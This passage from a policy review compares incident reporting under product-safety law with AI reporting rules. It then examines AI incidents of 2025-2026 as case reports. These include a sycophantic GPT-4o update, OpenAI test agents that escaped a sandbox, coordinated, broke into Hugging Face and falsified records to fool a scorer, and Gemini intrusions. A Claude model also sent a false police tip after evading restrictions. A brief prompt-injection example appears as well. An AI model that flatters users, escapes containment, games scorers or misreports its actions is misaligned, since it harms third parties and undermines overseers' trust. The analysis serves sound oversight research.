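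The sentences came almost 13 years after the executives learned of the danger. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) counts only one other company that has resolved a criminal case under the Act. That company, Royal Sovereign, sold air conditioners that could catch fire. In November 2010 it told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the air conditioners. Prosecutors say it knew of at least 16 fires and kept selling the machines. A woman died in a fire in 2016, and Royal Sovereign didn't recall them until 2021.

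In April 2026 a court fined Royal Sovereign $8 million, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*. The company had also agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16,025,000, but the government suspended all but $100,000 because the company had so little money, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Pleads Guilty and Agrees to Restitution and Civil Penalty*. It has since stopped selling consumer products. The size of the maximum fine hardly matters to a company in that position, and its managers may worry only about going to prison.

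In both cases customers had complained about fires, and Royal Sovereign's customers had also sued. Even so, more than a decade passed between the company's false statement and the recall.

### Honda's missing deaths and injuries

Since 2003, carmakers have had to send NHTSA an "early warning" report every quarter. It lists each claim or notice that a possible defect killed or injured someone, and gives counts of customer complaints, warranty claims and similar items. The reports let NHTSA look for patterns that might justify a recall.

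Between 2003 and 2014, Honda failed to report 1,729 claims about deaths and injuries, as well as some warranty claims. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015), Honda paid $35 million for each of the two failures, the most the law then allowed. Congress later raised the limit to $105 million.

Honda acknowledged in NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014 that its reporting system skipped claims because employees hadn't properly entered the dates they arrived. Coding errors caused it to miss other claims. Honda had also interpreted "notice" too narrowly and excluded some documents from third parties. An AI developer with millions of complaints could easily make the same mistakes without intending to hide anything.

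Honda had to write new procedures, train its staff every year and complete two outside audits with public results. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2016 after Honda had met these obligations, but specified that the closure wasn't a judgment on how well Honda had performed (NHTSA, 2016).

In October 2014 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told NHTSA about a death in 2009 and a serious injury in 2013 that were missing from Honda's reports, according to Claims Journal's *Honda Starts Third Party Audit Into Injuries and Deaths* (2014). Honda had commissioned an outside audit in September, and it briefed NHTSA on the early findings on October 17, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Honda's Early Warning Report Audit & NHTSA Special Order*. Some of the missing claims involved Takata airbags, which could burst and injure occupants.

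NHTSA could have acted much sooner. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) describes an unnamed manufacturer whose details match Honda's. Two NHTSA employees called the manufacturer in late 2011 or early 2012 to ask about inconsistencies in its reports. They never got a full explanation, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the manufacturer confessed in October 2014.

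The inspector general found that NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check these reports. The head of its defects office said the office relied on an "honor system". Its staff asked manufacturers for the documents behind their figures about 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but about four times a year from 2010 to 2014. Staff also said some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". In 2004, NHTSA discovered that a maker of recreational vehicles wasn't reporting deaths and injuries, but did nothing for almost ten years.

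Even an honest report doesn't help if nobody understands it. In 2007 General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report that named a faulty ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags hadn't opened in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report and didn't note the connection between the switch and the airbags. GM began recalling cars over the switch in 2014, and investigators have linked the defect to more than 110 deaths.

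These findings are more than ten years old, and NHTSA has since relied more on outsiders. Its 2020 settlements with Hyundai and Kia over engine recalls required each company to hire an auditor who would report directly to the agency. NHTSA put Hyundai's total penalty at $140 million. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee who had supplied information for the case. This was NHTSA's first award under a law that gives whistleblowers up to 30% of the money the agency collects. Similar rewards might be especially useful for AI, because people who work with a company's internal data can reveal faults that no customer could discover.

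### An incomplete report about a self-driving car

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and sent an update on October 11. Neither report mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian, so anyone who relied on them alone would have been misled. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, Cruise had given the agency video of the whole event on October 3, before filing its first report. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested.

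Similarly, the California Public Utilities Commission did not get the full video until October 19, after it formally requested data. In a blog post five days later, Cruise said it had "proactively" shared information.

Cruise paid three penalties:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 |

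The first penalty was the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days when Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The last was part of an agreement to settle a criminal charge. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. They deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

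NHTSA's order also required information that the agency doesn't normally collect. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it ran, how many miles they drove in each zip code and which traffic laws they broke. It also had to describe its important software updates, the benchmarks it used to judge its cars' safety, and the results that would lead it to expand or reduce its service. Because Cruise had filed a bad incident report, NHTSA now regularly saw information about the company's internal testing. NHTSA still had to trust Cruise's figures, but it could compare them with crashes and mileage.

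General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, less than three months after the order, so there was little time to see whether the arrangement worked.

### Recalls and lost permits

Recalls can cost a company far more than a fine, so companies sometimes resist them. The CPSC can order a recall, but if the company objects, the agency must first hold a hearing, which can take years. With Peloton, it used publicity instead, warning the public on April 17, 2021, to stop using the Tread+ treadmill. Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation of the treadmill, and Peloton agreed to a recall on May 5.

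Recall violations are often easy to see, because someone is selling a product that the regulator has publicly declared dangerous. *CPSC Escalates Enforcement in 2026* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the CPSC looks for such products online and has now sent its 100,000th notice requesting the removal of a listing for a recalled or banned product. Peloton's deliveries of recalled treadmills were less visible, and the company found and reported them itself.

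Losing the permit it needed to operate did Cruise more damage than its three fines, which came to about $2.1 million. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took the permit away in October 2023. Cruise then suspended driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on robotaxis. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the incomplete reports weren't the only reason it gave up.

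Most AI developers need no permit, so a regulator would have none to revoke. It could still order a company to withdraw a product where the law allows this, as the EU's AI Act does. A developer could withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers within minutes, so a long delay would be harder to excuse.

### Reporting duties in European product law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 13, 2024, to consumer products that more specific safety rules don't cover. A manufacturer must report an accident without undue delay if its product caused death or serious harm to someone's health. If it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem and inform consumers and the authorities. National authorities can order a recall. Manufacturers must also consider any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they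 assess a product's safety, so the regulation is clearly meant to cover products that contain AI.

Each EU country sets its own penalties. The Commission had proposed a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, but legislators dropped this, so the penalty for not reporting an accident depends on where the company sells. A company that doesn't report also risks being found out, because others may know about the accident. Importers and distributors have to tell the manufacturer about accidents they learn of, online marketplaces have to report some accidents to the authorities, and consumers can complain through an EU website.

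The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, including software. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report. Reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

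Suppose attackers hide instructions in web pages that make an AI assistant on someone's computer send them private files. The maker would have to report this once it knew, even if nobody suffered the kind of harm that counts as serious under the AI Act. This duty wouldn't cover the dosing assistant's mistake with pounds, because no attacker was involved.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article that sets the fines doesn't apply until December 11, 2027, so for the first 15 months, a company that fails to report may face no fine under the Act itself. It could still be embarrassed, since security researchers often discover such attacks independently and publish their findings.

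### Lawsuits after a product is on sale

A victim who sues doesn't have to wait for a regulator to discover that a company kept quiet. Many American states require sellers to warn customers about dangers that they discover after a sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, says that a seller must give a warning if a reasonable person would do so. This depends on whether:

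- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A toaster company may not know who bought its toasters, but the company behind the dosing assistant could search its logs for parents who entered a weight in pounds and message them the same day. If courts apply the duty to warn after sale to chatbots, a developer would have few excuses for not warning people. But American courts are still working out when software counts as a product, and some states don't recognize this duty.

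The EU has settled the first of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm that their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. This covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, though not property or data used only for work. A company that controls its product through updates can also be liable for defects that appear after release.

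Normally the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This could be very hard with a language model, so the directive helps the victim in two ways. First, if the victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The judge can take steps to protect trade secrets.

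The second is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can still try to rebut these presumptions.

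Suppose a parent sues over the doubled dose of fever medicine and produces a screenshot of the conversation. A court could order the company to hand over its test results and any earlier complaints about weights given in pounds. If the company refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. If it complied, the parent's lawyer might discover that all 2,000 test questions used kilograms.

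This gives developers a reason to test well, since good records could help them answer a claim. But if a test finds a fault, a victim can later demand the record of it. Even so, a developer gains little by not testing, because it is liable even if it wasn't careless. It can claim that a defect was undiscoverable only if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed it, not because it never ran the test.

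Lawsuits can also expose failures to report. Some of the airbag incidents missing from Honda's reports had already led to lawsuits, through which an outsider could find them. But a confidential settlement may keep such evidence from the public, and someone who doesn't know that an AI system caused their injury won't sue its developer.

### When keeping quiet pays

The value of a penalty depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous fault. Once the fault becomes public, repairs and lost sales will cost the company $10 million. It can report the fault and pay that now, or it can stay silent. If someone finds out, it will pay the same $10 million plus a fine. If the chance of discovery is p and the fine is F, the expected cost of silence in millions of dollars is

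p × (10 + F)

Suppose reporting a defect would cost a company $10 million. If the company stays silent and is caught, it pays that $10 million plus a fine of $17.15 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, silence costs an average of $5.4 million, so a company that cares only about money won't report.

Doubling the fine raises the cost of staying silent to about $8.9 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting. Doubling the chance of discovery to 40% raises it to about $10.9 million, enough that the company should report. Raising the chance of discovery is more effective because a company that is caught pays for repairs and lost sales as well as the fine. A regulator with limited influence might therefore do better to ask for more inspectors than for bigger fines.

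The next table gives the chance of discovery at which reporting becomes cheaper, using real fines and the same invented $10 million.

| Fine | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum per violation for large AI developers | 91% |
| $17.15 million, the limit for a series of consumer-product violations | 37% |
| $70 million, Honda's total | 12.5% |
| $600 million, the EU maximum for an AI developer with $20 billion in annual revenue | 1.6% |

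These figures assume that the company pays the maximum fine promptly, which tends to overstate the deterrent. On the other hand, they leave out compensation. If silence led to more injuries and the company had to pay victims another $30 million when it was discovered, the consumer-product fine would be enough at a 17.5% chance of discovery. The figures also leave out prison, a penalty the company can't take on for its executives.

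Nobody knows how likely a company is to be caught if it fails to report a problem. The cases above include only companies that were caught, and NHTSA was hardly checking in 2015. With AI, regulators are probably much more likely to find out about a robotaxi driving in a closed freeway lane than about bad medical advice in a private chat. The EU's AI Office can investigate on its own, which makes its large fines more likely to work. California relies more on employees to speak up.

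### Enforcement in product-safety law and AI law

The comparison below covers the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. General criminal law may also apply to AI developers. Prosecutors used one such law, which prohibits obstructing an investigation, against Cruise.

| Mechanism | Found in | Product-safety law | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for late or missing reports | Both | Peloton, Honda | EU and California; New York and Illinois from 2027 |
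| Penalties for false or misleading information | Both | Cruise | EU and the state laws |
| Prison for executives who willfully fail to report | Product-safety law only | Gree | None in these laws |
| Outside audits or monitoring after a violation | Both, but limited in AI law | Honda, Hyundai, Johnson Health Tech | The EU's AI Office can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Orders to recall or withdraw a product | Both | Consumer products and vehicles | EU only |
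| Loss of a permit to operate | Product-safety law only | Cruise, in California | Most AI products need no permit |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Product-safety law only | Vehicles, as in the Hyundai case | California protects some employees but doesn't pay them |
| Compensation for victims | Product-safety law only | Duty to warn after sale; EU Product Liability Directive, which also covers AI software | None in these laws; victims must use general liability law |

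## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 as case reports

Regulators learned what Peloton and Honda had withheld partly by demanding the companies' records. Most of the public evidence about recent AI incidents comes from developers that chose to publish it, and some comes from victims and journalists. These accounts are like a doctor's case report, which follows one patient closely. They can show how a fault got past a company's tests and who heard about it, but not how common such faults are.

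The same questions apply to each case. Had the developer's internal testing looked for the fault? Who noticed it, and whom did the developer tell? Did any law require a report, and did the developer change its tests afterward?

Most of the incidents involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

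On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's account, published the following week, the update had done well on the company's standard question sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results looked good.

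The trial was badly suited to catching this fault because people often enjoy flattery. The problem became obvious only with wider use, as users posted examples online. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

No law required OpenAI to report any of this, because the EU's and California's reporting duties hadn't begun. Even now, neither would clearly apply unless the flattery led to something like serious harm to someone's health.

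OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, let behavior problems block a release, and invite some users to try new versions early. This is close to ideal for turning a complaint into a new test question, and it happened without a duty to report. But the fault was unusually easy to see, because millions of people had the same model and many noticed the same change. The dosing assistant's mistake with pounds would affect far fewer people, and most of them wouldn't recognize it.

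### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for ways to cheat, got out of the sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

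OpenAI had therefore tested internally whether the models could hack, but not whether they would hack a third party during the test. It built a test for that only after the incident.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, and by July 20 its staff had connected that activity to the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

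OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes these:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.
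- On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The incident managers hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

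OpenAI's monitoring detected trouble, but its staff misjudged how serious it was. An outside authority might have judged it differently, but the reporting laws would hardly have helped, because they mostly require a report only after serious harm.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model that drove most of the attack. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and testing, and in its employees' coding work. It expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also plans to test models for unauthorized actions throughout their development, including models it will never release.

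The company says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the run continued after an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra alerts.

In its new test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about the product customers use, but less so about research models, which OpenAI often runs without those protections.

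### What outside investigators were allowed to examine

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk report, worked with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done.

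*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

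The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so a correct solution would have been of little use to them.

This difference affects what a developer should test next. If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better might solve much of the problem. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, the developer also has to worry about whether its test results are genuine. The investigators found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The falsifications were all small, but they weaken the usual assumption that a developer can trust its own records of a test.

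OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organizational failures.

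OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they didn't check OpenAI's own report, so outsiders still depend on the company to learn what its staff knew and when. The same question decided the size of Peloton's fine, but in that case the regulator could demand the records. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

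### The state definition applied to the breach

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, though only California's law was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the breach.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so none of the three applies. One of them covers a developer losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured, so it excludes this incident even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

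The remaining category, deception, requires three elements. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports on August 26. The last column adds findings from those reports.

| Element | What the public knew in July | What the August reports added |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this | Some agents falsified records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer |
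| This happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception | The test was designed to measure hacking ability | Nothing that changes the answer |
| The behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No injuries and limited financial loss | Hundreds of agents had cooperated on the attack |

The August reports make the first element look stronger than it did in July, but it is still open to dispute. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that reasoned about falsifying records were trying to trick the scorer, not a person. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor monitoring. The state could reply that OpenAI uses the scorer to find out what its models can do, so fooling the scorer deceives OpenAI.

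Arnold and Llerena think the second element is arguably met and the third is the hardest to meet. They note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it potentially more dangerous, and this breach fell far short of mass injury. But California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this attack was one, though on a far smaller scale.

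California officials decided that the breach wasn't reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This reading of the law is defensible, especially on the third element. However, Snow spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified records was published, though the state may have known more than the public at the time.

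An official often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk without the details that a report would contain. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

A mandatory report would also have given California very little information. According to Arnold and Llerena, state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI decided what to include in its voluntary report, but the report runs to more than 30 pages and answers many of the questions they raised in July, including how the company detected the breach and whether similar events had happened before.

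An earlier reporting threshold could have helped. If the law had required a report when responders found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have made it due on July 8, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Even the faster report would have helped only if somebody had read it at once and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

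### Whether European law required a report

OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. Commentators disagree about whether it had to.

Bastians and Herbosch, writing for Lawfare, a website about law and security, call the incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, states that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the attack. It links to Bastians and Herbosch for support, but their doubts are about future incidents, not this one.

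The definition is open to argument because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agents obtained personal data, a lawyer might argue that the incident breached a fundamental right, since EU law treats data protection as one. The agents also copied private code, but it is unclear whether that counts as serious harm to property.

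Fischer and Presta acknowledge that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance isn't binding. The voluntary Code of Practice also covers such breaches, so a company that follows it would have good reason to report a case like this one. A company that hasn't signed the code could more easily argue that it had no duty to report, so the disagreement may matter more for the next developer than for OpenAI.

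### An information request, not a formal investigation

The Commission followed up in the autumn. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and "opened an investigation", but other accounts describe a more modest step. In October, Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office was demanding detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during cybersecurity tests. In November, Uuk summarized a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information.

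The open letter to EU leaders that month also supports this reading, since its signatories treated evaluations and fines as steps still to come. The autumn step is therefore best described as a request for information. It may lead to a formal investigation, but there is no good evidence that the Commission had opened one by the end of November.

A request still has some force because the Commission can fine a company that gives misleading answers. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

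These are partly questions about internal testing. The breach gave the Commission a reason to ask how OpenAI and Anthropic assess their models, much as the incomplete crash report led NHTSA to ask Cruise for its benchmarks. Asking them should make the AI Office somewhat less dependent on what developers choose to tell it, but it would learn more by checking the answers with its own tests.

### Incidents that came to light more slowly

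Hugging Face heard from OpenAI on the day the company realized its agents were involved. Other victims, and the public, waited much longer.

| Incident | How people outside the company learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | News report by Reuters | More than three months after the incident |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's email to the government | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
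| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | Google's response to The Wall Street Journal | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Disclosure by Anthropic | About two months after the tip |

The German website incident took place in May, the same month OpenAI's staff first noticed agents misusing the internet. Mission Local reports that California's law didn't cover this incident either. The public learned of it from journalists in September, after OpenAI had published its long technical report on Hugging Face. A company can therefore publish a detailed report on one incident without disclosing others.

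The Medicare portal publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. When OpenAI finally told the government about the breach, it emailed a general public inbox. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until it had finished investigating. The EU's rules for high-risk systems name the authority that must receive a report and let a company file an incomplete one first. Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach.

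OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face incident faster because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI had more control over the timing with the Australian government. Two incidents can't prove this explanation, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a company's decision to report depends heavily on its chance of getting caught.

Gemini's intrusions happened while an outside lab was testing the model. Google told the public only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, though the three companies may have heard sooner. Letting independent labs do more of the testing, as is commonly proposed, can make the results more trustworthy, but their tests can also go wrong, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing and reporting that. The American state laws put the duty to report on the developer, which may not see everything that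 happens in a lab's test.

The false tip is the least harmful of these incidents and the closest to an ordinary error. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted it to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but the police told reporters that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable".

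None of the state laws would require anyone to report a false tip that hurt nobody. A report could still be useful as a record of a near miss, because a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a larger change to testing than any reporting law has yet produced.

Even the more serious intrusions fall outside most American rules. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the state threshold so far and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report one. The main federal law against hacking is hard to apply when a model acted against its developer's wishes, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorization.

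### Harm during the test itself

In several of these cases, the test itself caused the harm, whereas the usual argument about testing and reporting assumes that the public is exposed only after testing. In one such test, Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor a user of the model, and it had no chance to decide whether to accept the risk.

Duties that start when a product goes on sale don't cover harm caused by unreleased models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring OpenAI to monitor each model from its release date would never have applied to it. Companies also have good reasons to run their most capable models with fewer safeguards during tests, so a model can be more dangerous before release than afterward.

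California's law isn't limited to released models, but its definition of an incident didn't cover the breach. OpenAI had previously opposed the law, but in August the company asked the state to extend it to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate in Europe over who is responsible when a system causes harm before it goes on sale.

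Economic models of release usually treat testing as something that takes the company's money and time. These incidents show that testing can also harm outsiders. Testing can still be justified, since an AI model able to break into Hugging Face from a sandbox could do at least as much damage after release. But a regulator who demands more tests of dangerous abilities should also ask how well the developer contains those tests.

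Containment can make a test less realistic. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access protects outsiders, but an agent that can't reach real websites may behave differently from one that can. OpenAI had the same problem when it simulated the responses of real tools.

By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, a duty to report accidents during tests could discourage testing, especially if it covered escapes that the developer stopped before they affected anyone else. Those escapes could also give a regulator the earliest warning.

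### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

Known incidents are a poor sample of all incidents because they include only those that someone noticed and made public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Most have attracted far less attention than the Hugging Face breach.

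The sample probably overrepresents intrusions into computer systems. Hugging Face could discover its breach because it keeps detailed records of server activity and employs people who read them, but a parent who follows wrong advice about a fever keeps no such record. The flattering update is the only one of these cases that concerns bad answers to ordinary users, although users receive far more answers than there are security tests.

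Companies that look harder for problems, or publish more of what they find, will appear more often in case reports. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the cases here, and both have searched their old records and published the results. OpenAI found some of the early events only when it went back through its logs after the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI staff first revealed at a security conference in August that the activity had begun in May. The technical report then dated the first file that agents wrote without permission to April 20. A competitor that never searched its logs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to the companies that cooperate than to those that don't.

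These cases also cannot provide a failure rate. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests and that about 1,200 of them used the message board. That is a few percent, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave in this way, because the agents influenced one another and many had impossible tasks. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so 700 agents that join the same attack after reading the same messages are closer to one failure than to 700.

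## Reviews of reporting systems and proposals for AI

Case reports can't show how often developers monitor their products or tell anyone about failures. Studies that compare many incidents or reporting systems come closer to showing this, but most of the systems they cover deal with medicines, aircraft and other older technologies.

### Signs of monitoring in 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared AI incidents with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that seemed less relevant. That left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the text about each incident for keywords.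 Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

In 77.1% of the incidents, the researchers found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act describes. They found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 was relevant. But in 57.5% of incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred.

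These figures measure how much the public can see of companies' monitoring and reporting, which is very little. They are not rates of lawbreaking, although the study uses the word "non-compliant", because neither article had taken effect when the incidents happened. News stories about faulty AI systems also rarely mention whether the company had a monitoring plan, and a confidential report to an authority would not appear in them.

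Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. Of the 24, 87.5% at least partly met the study's test for Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues think monitoring may improve compliance, but acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

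A more basic problem is that the test for Article 72 included how an incident came to light, so incidents that companies detected themselves scored well on monitoring partly by definition. The database also depends on public accounts and mostly omits faults that companies found and fixed quietly. Companies therefore probably detect more than 5% of incidents themselves.

### Separating harm from use

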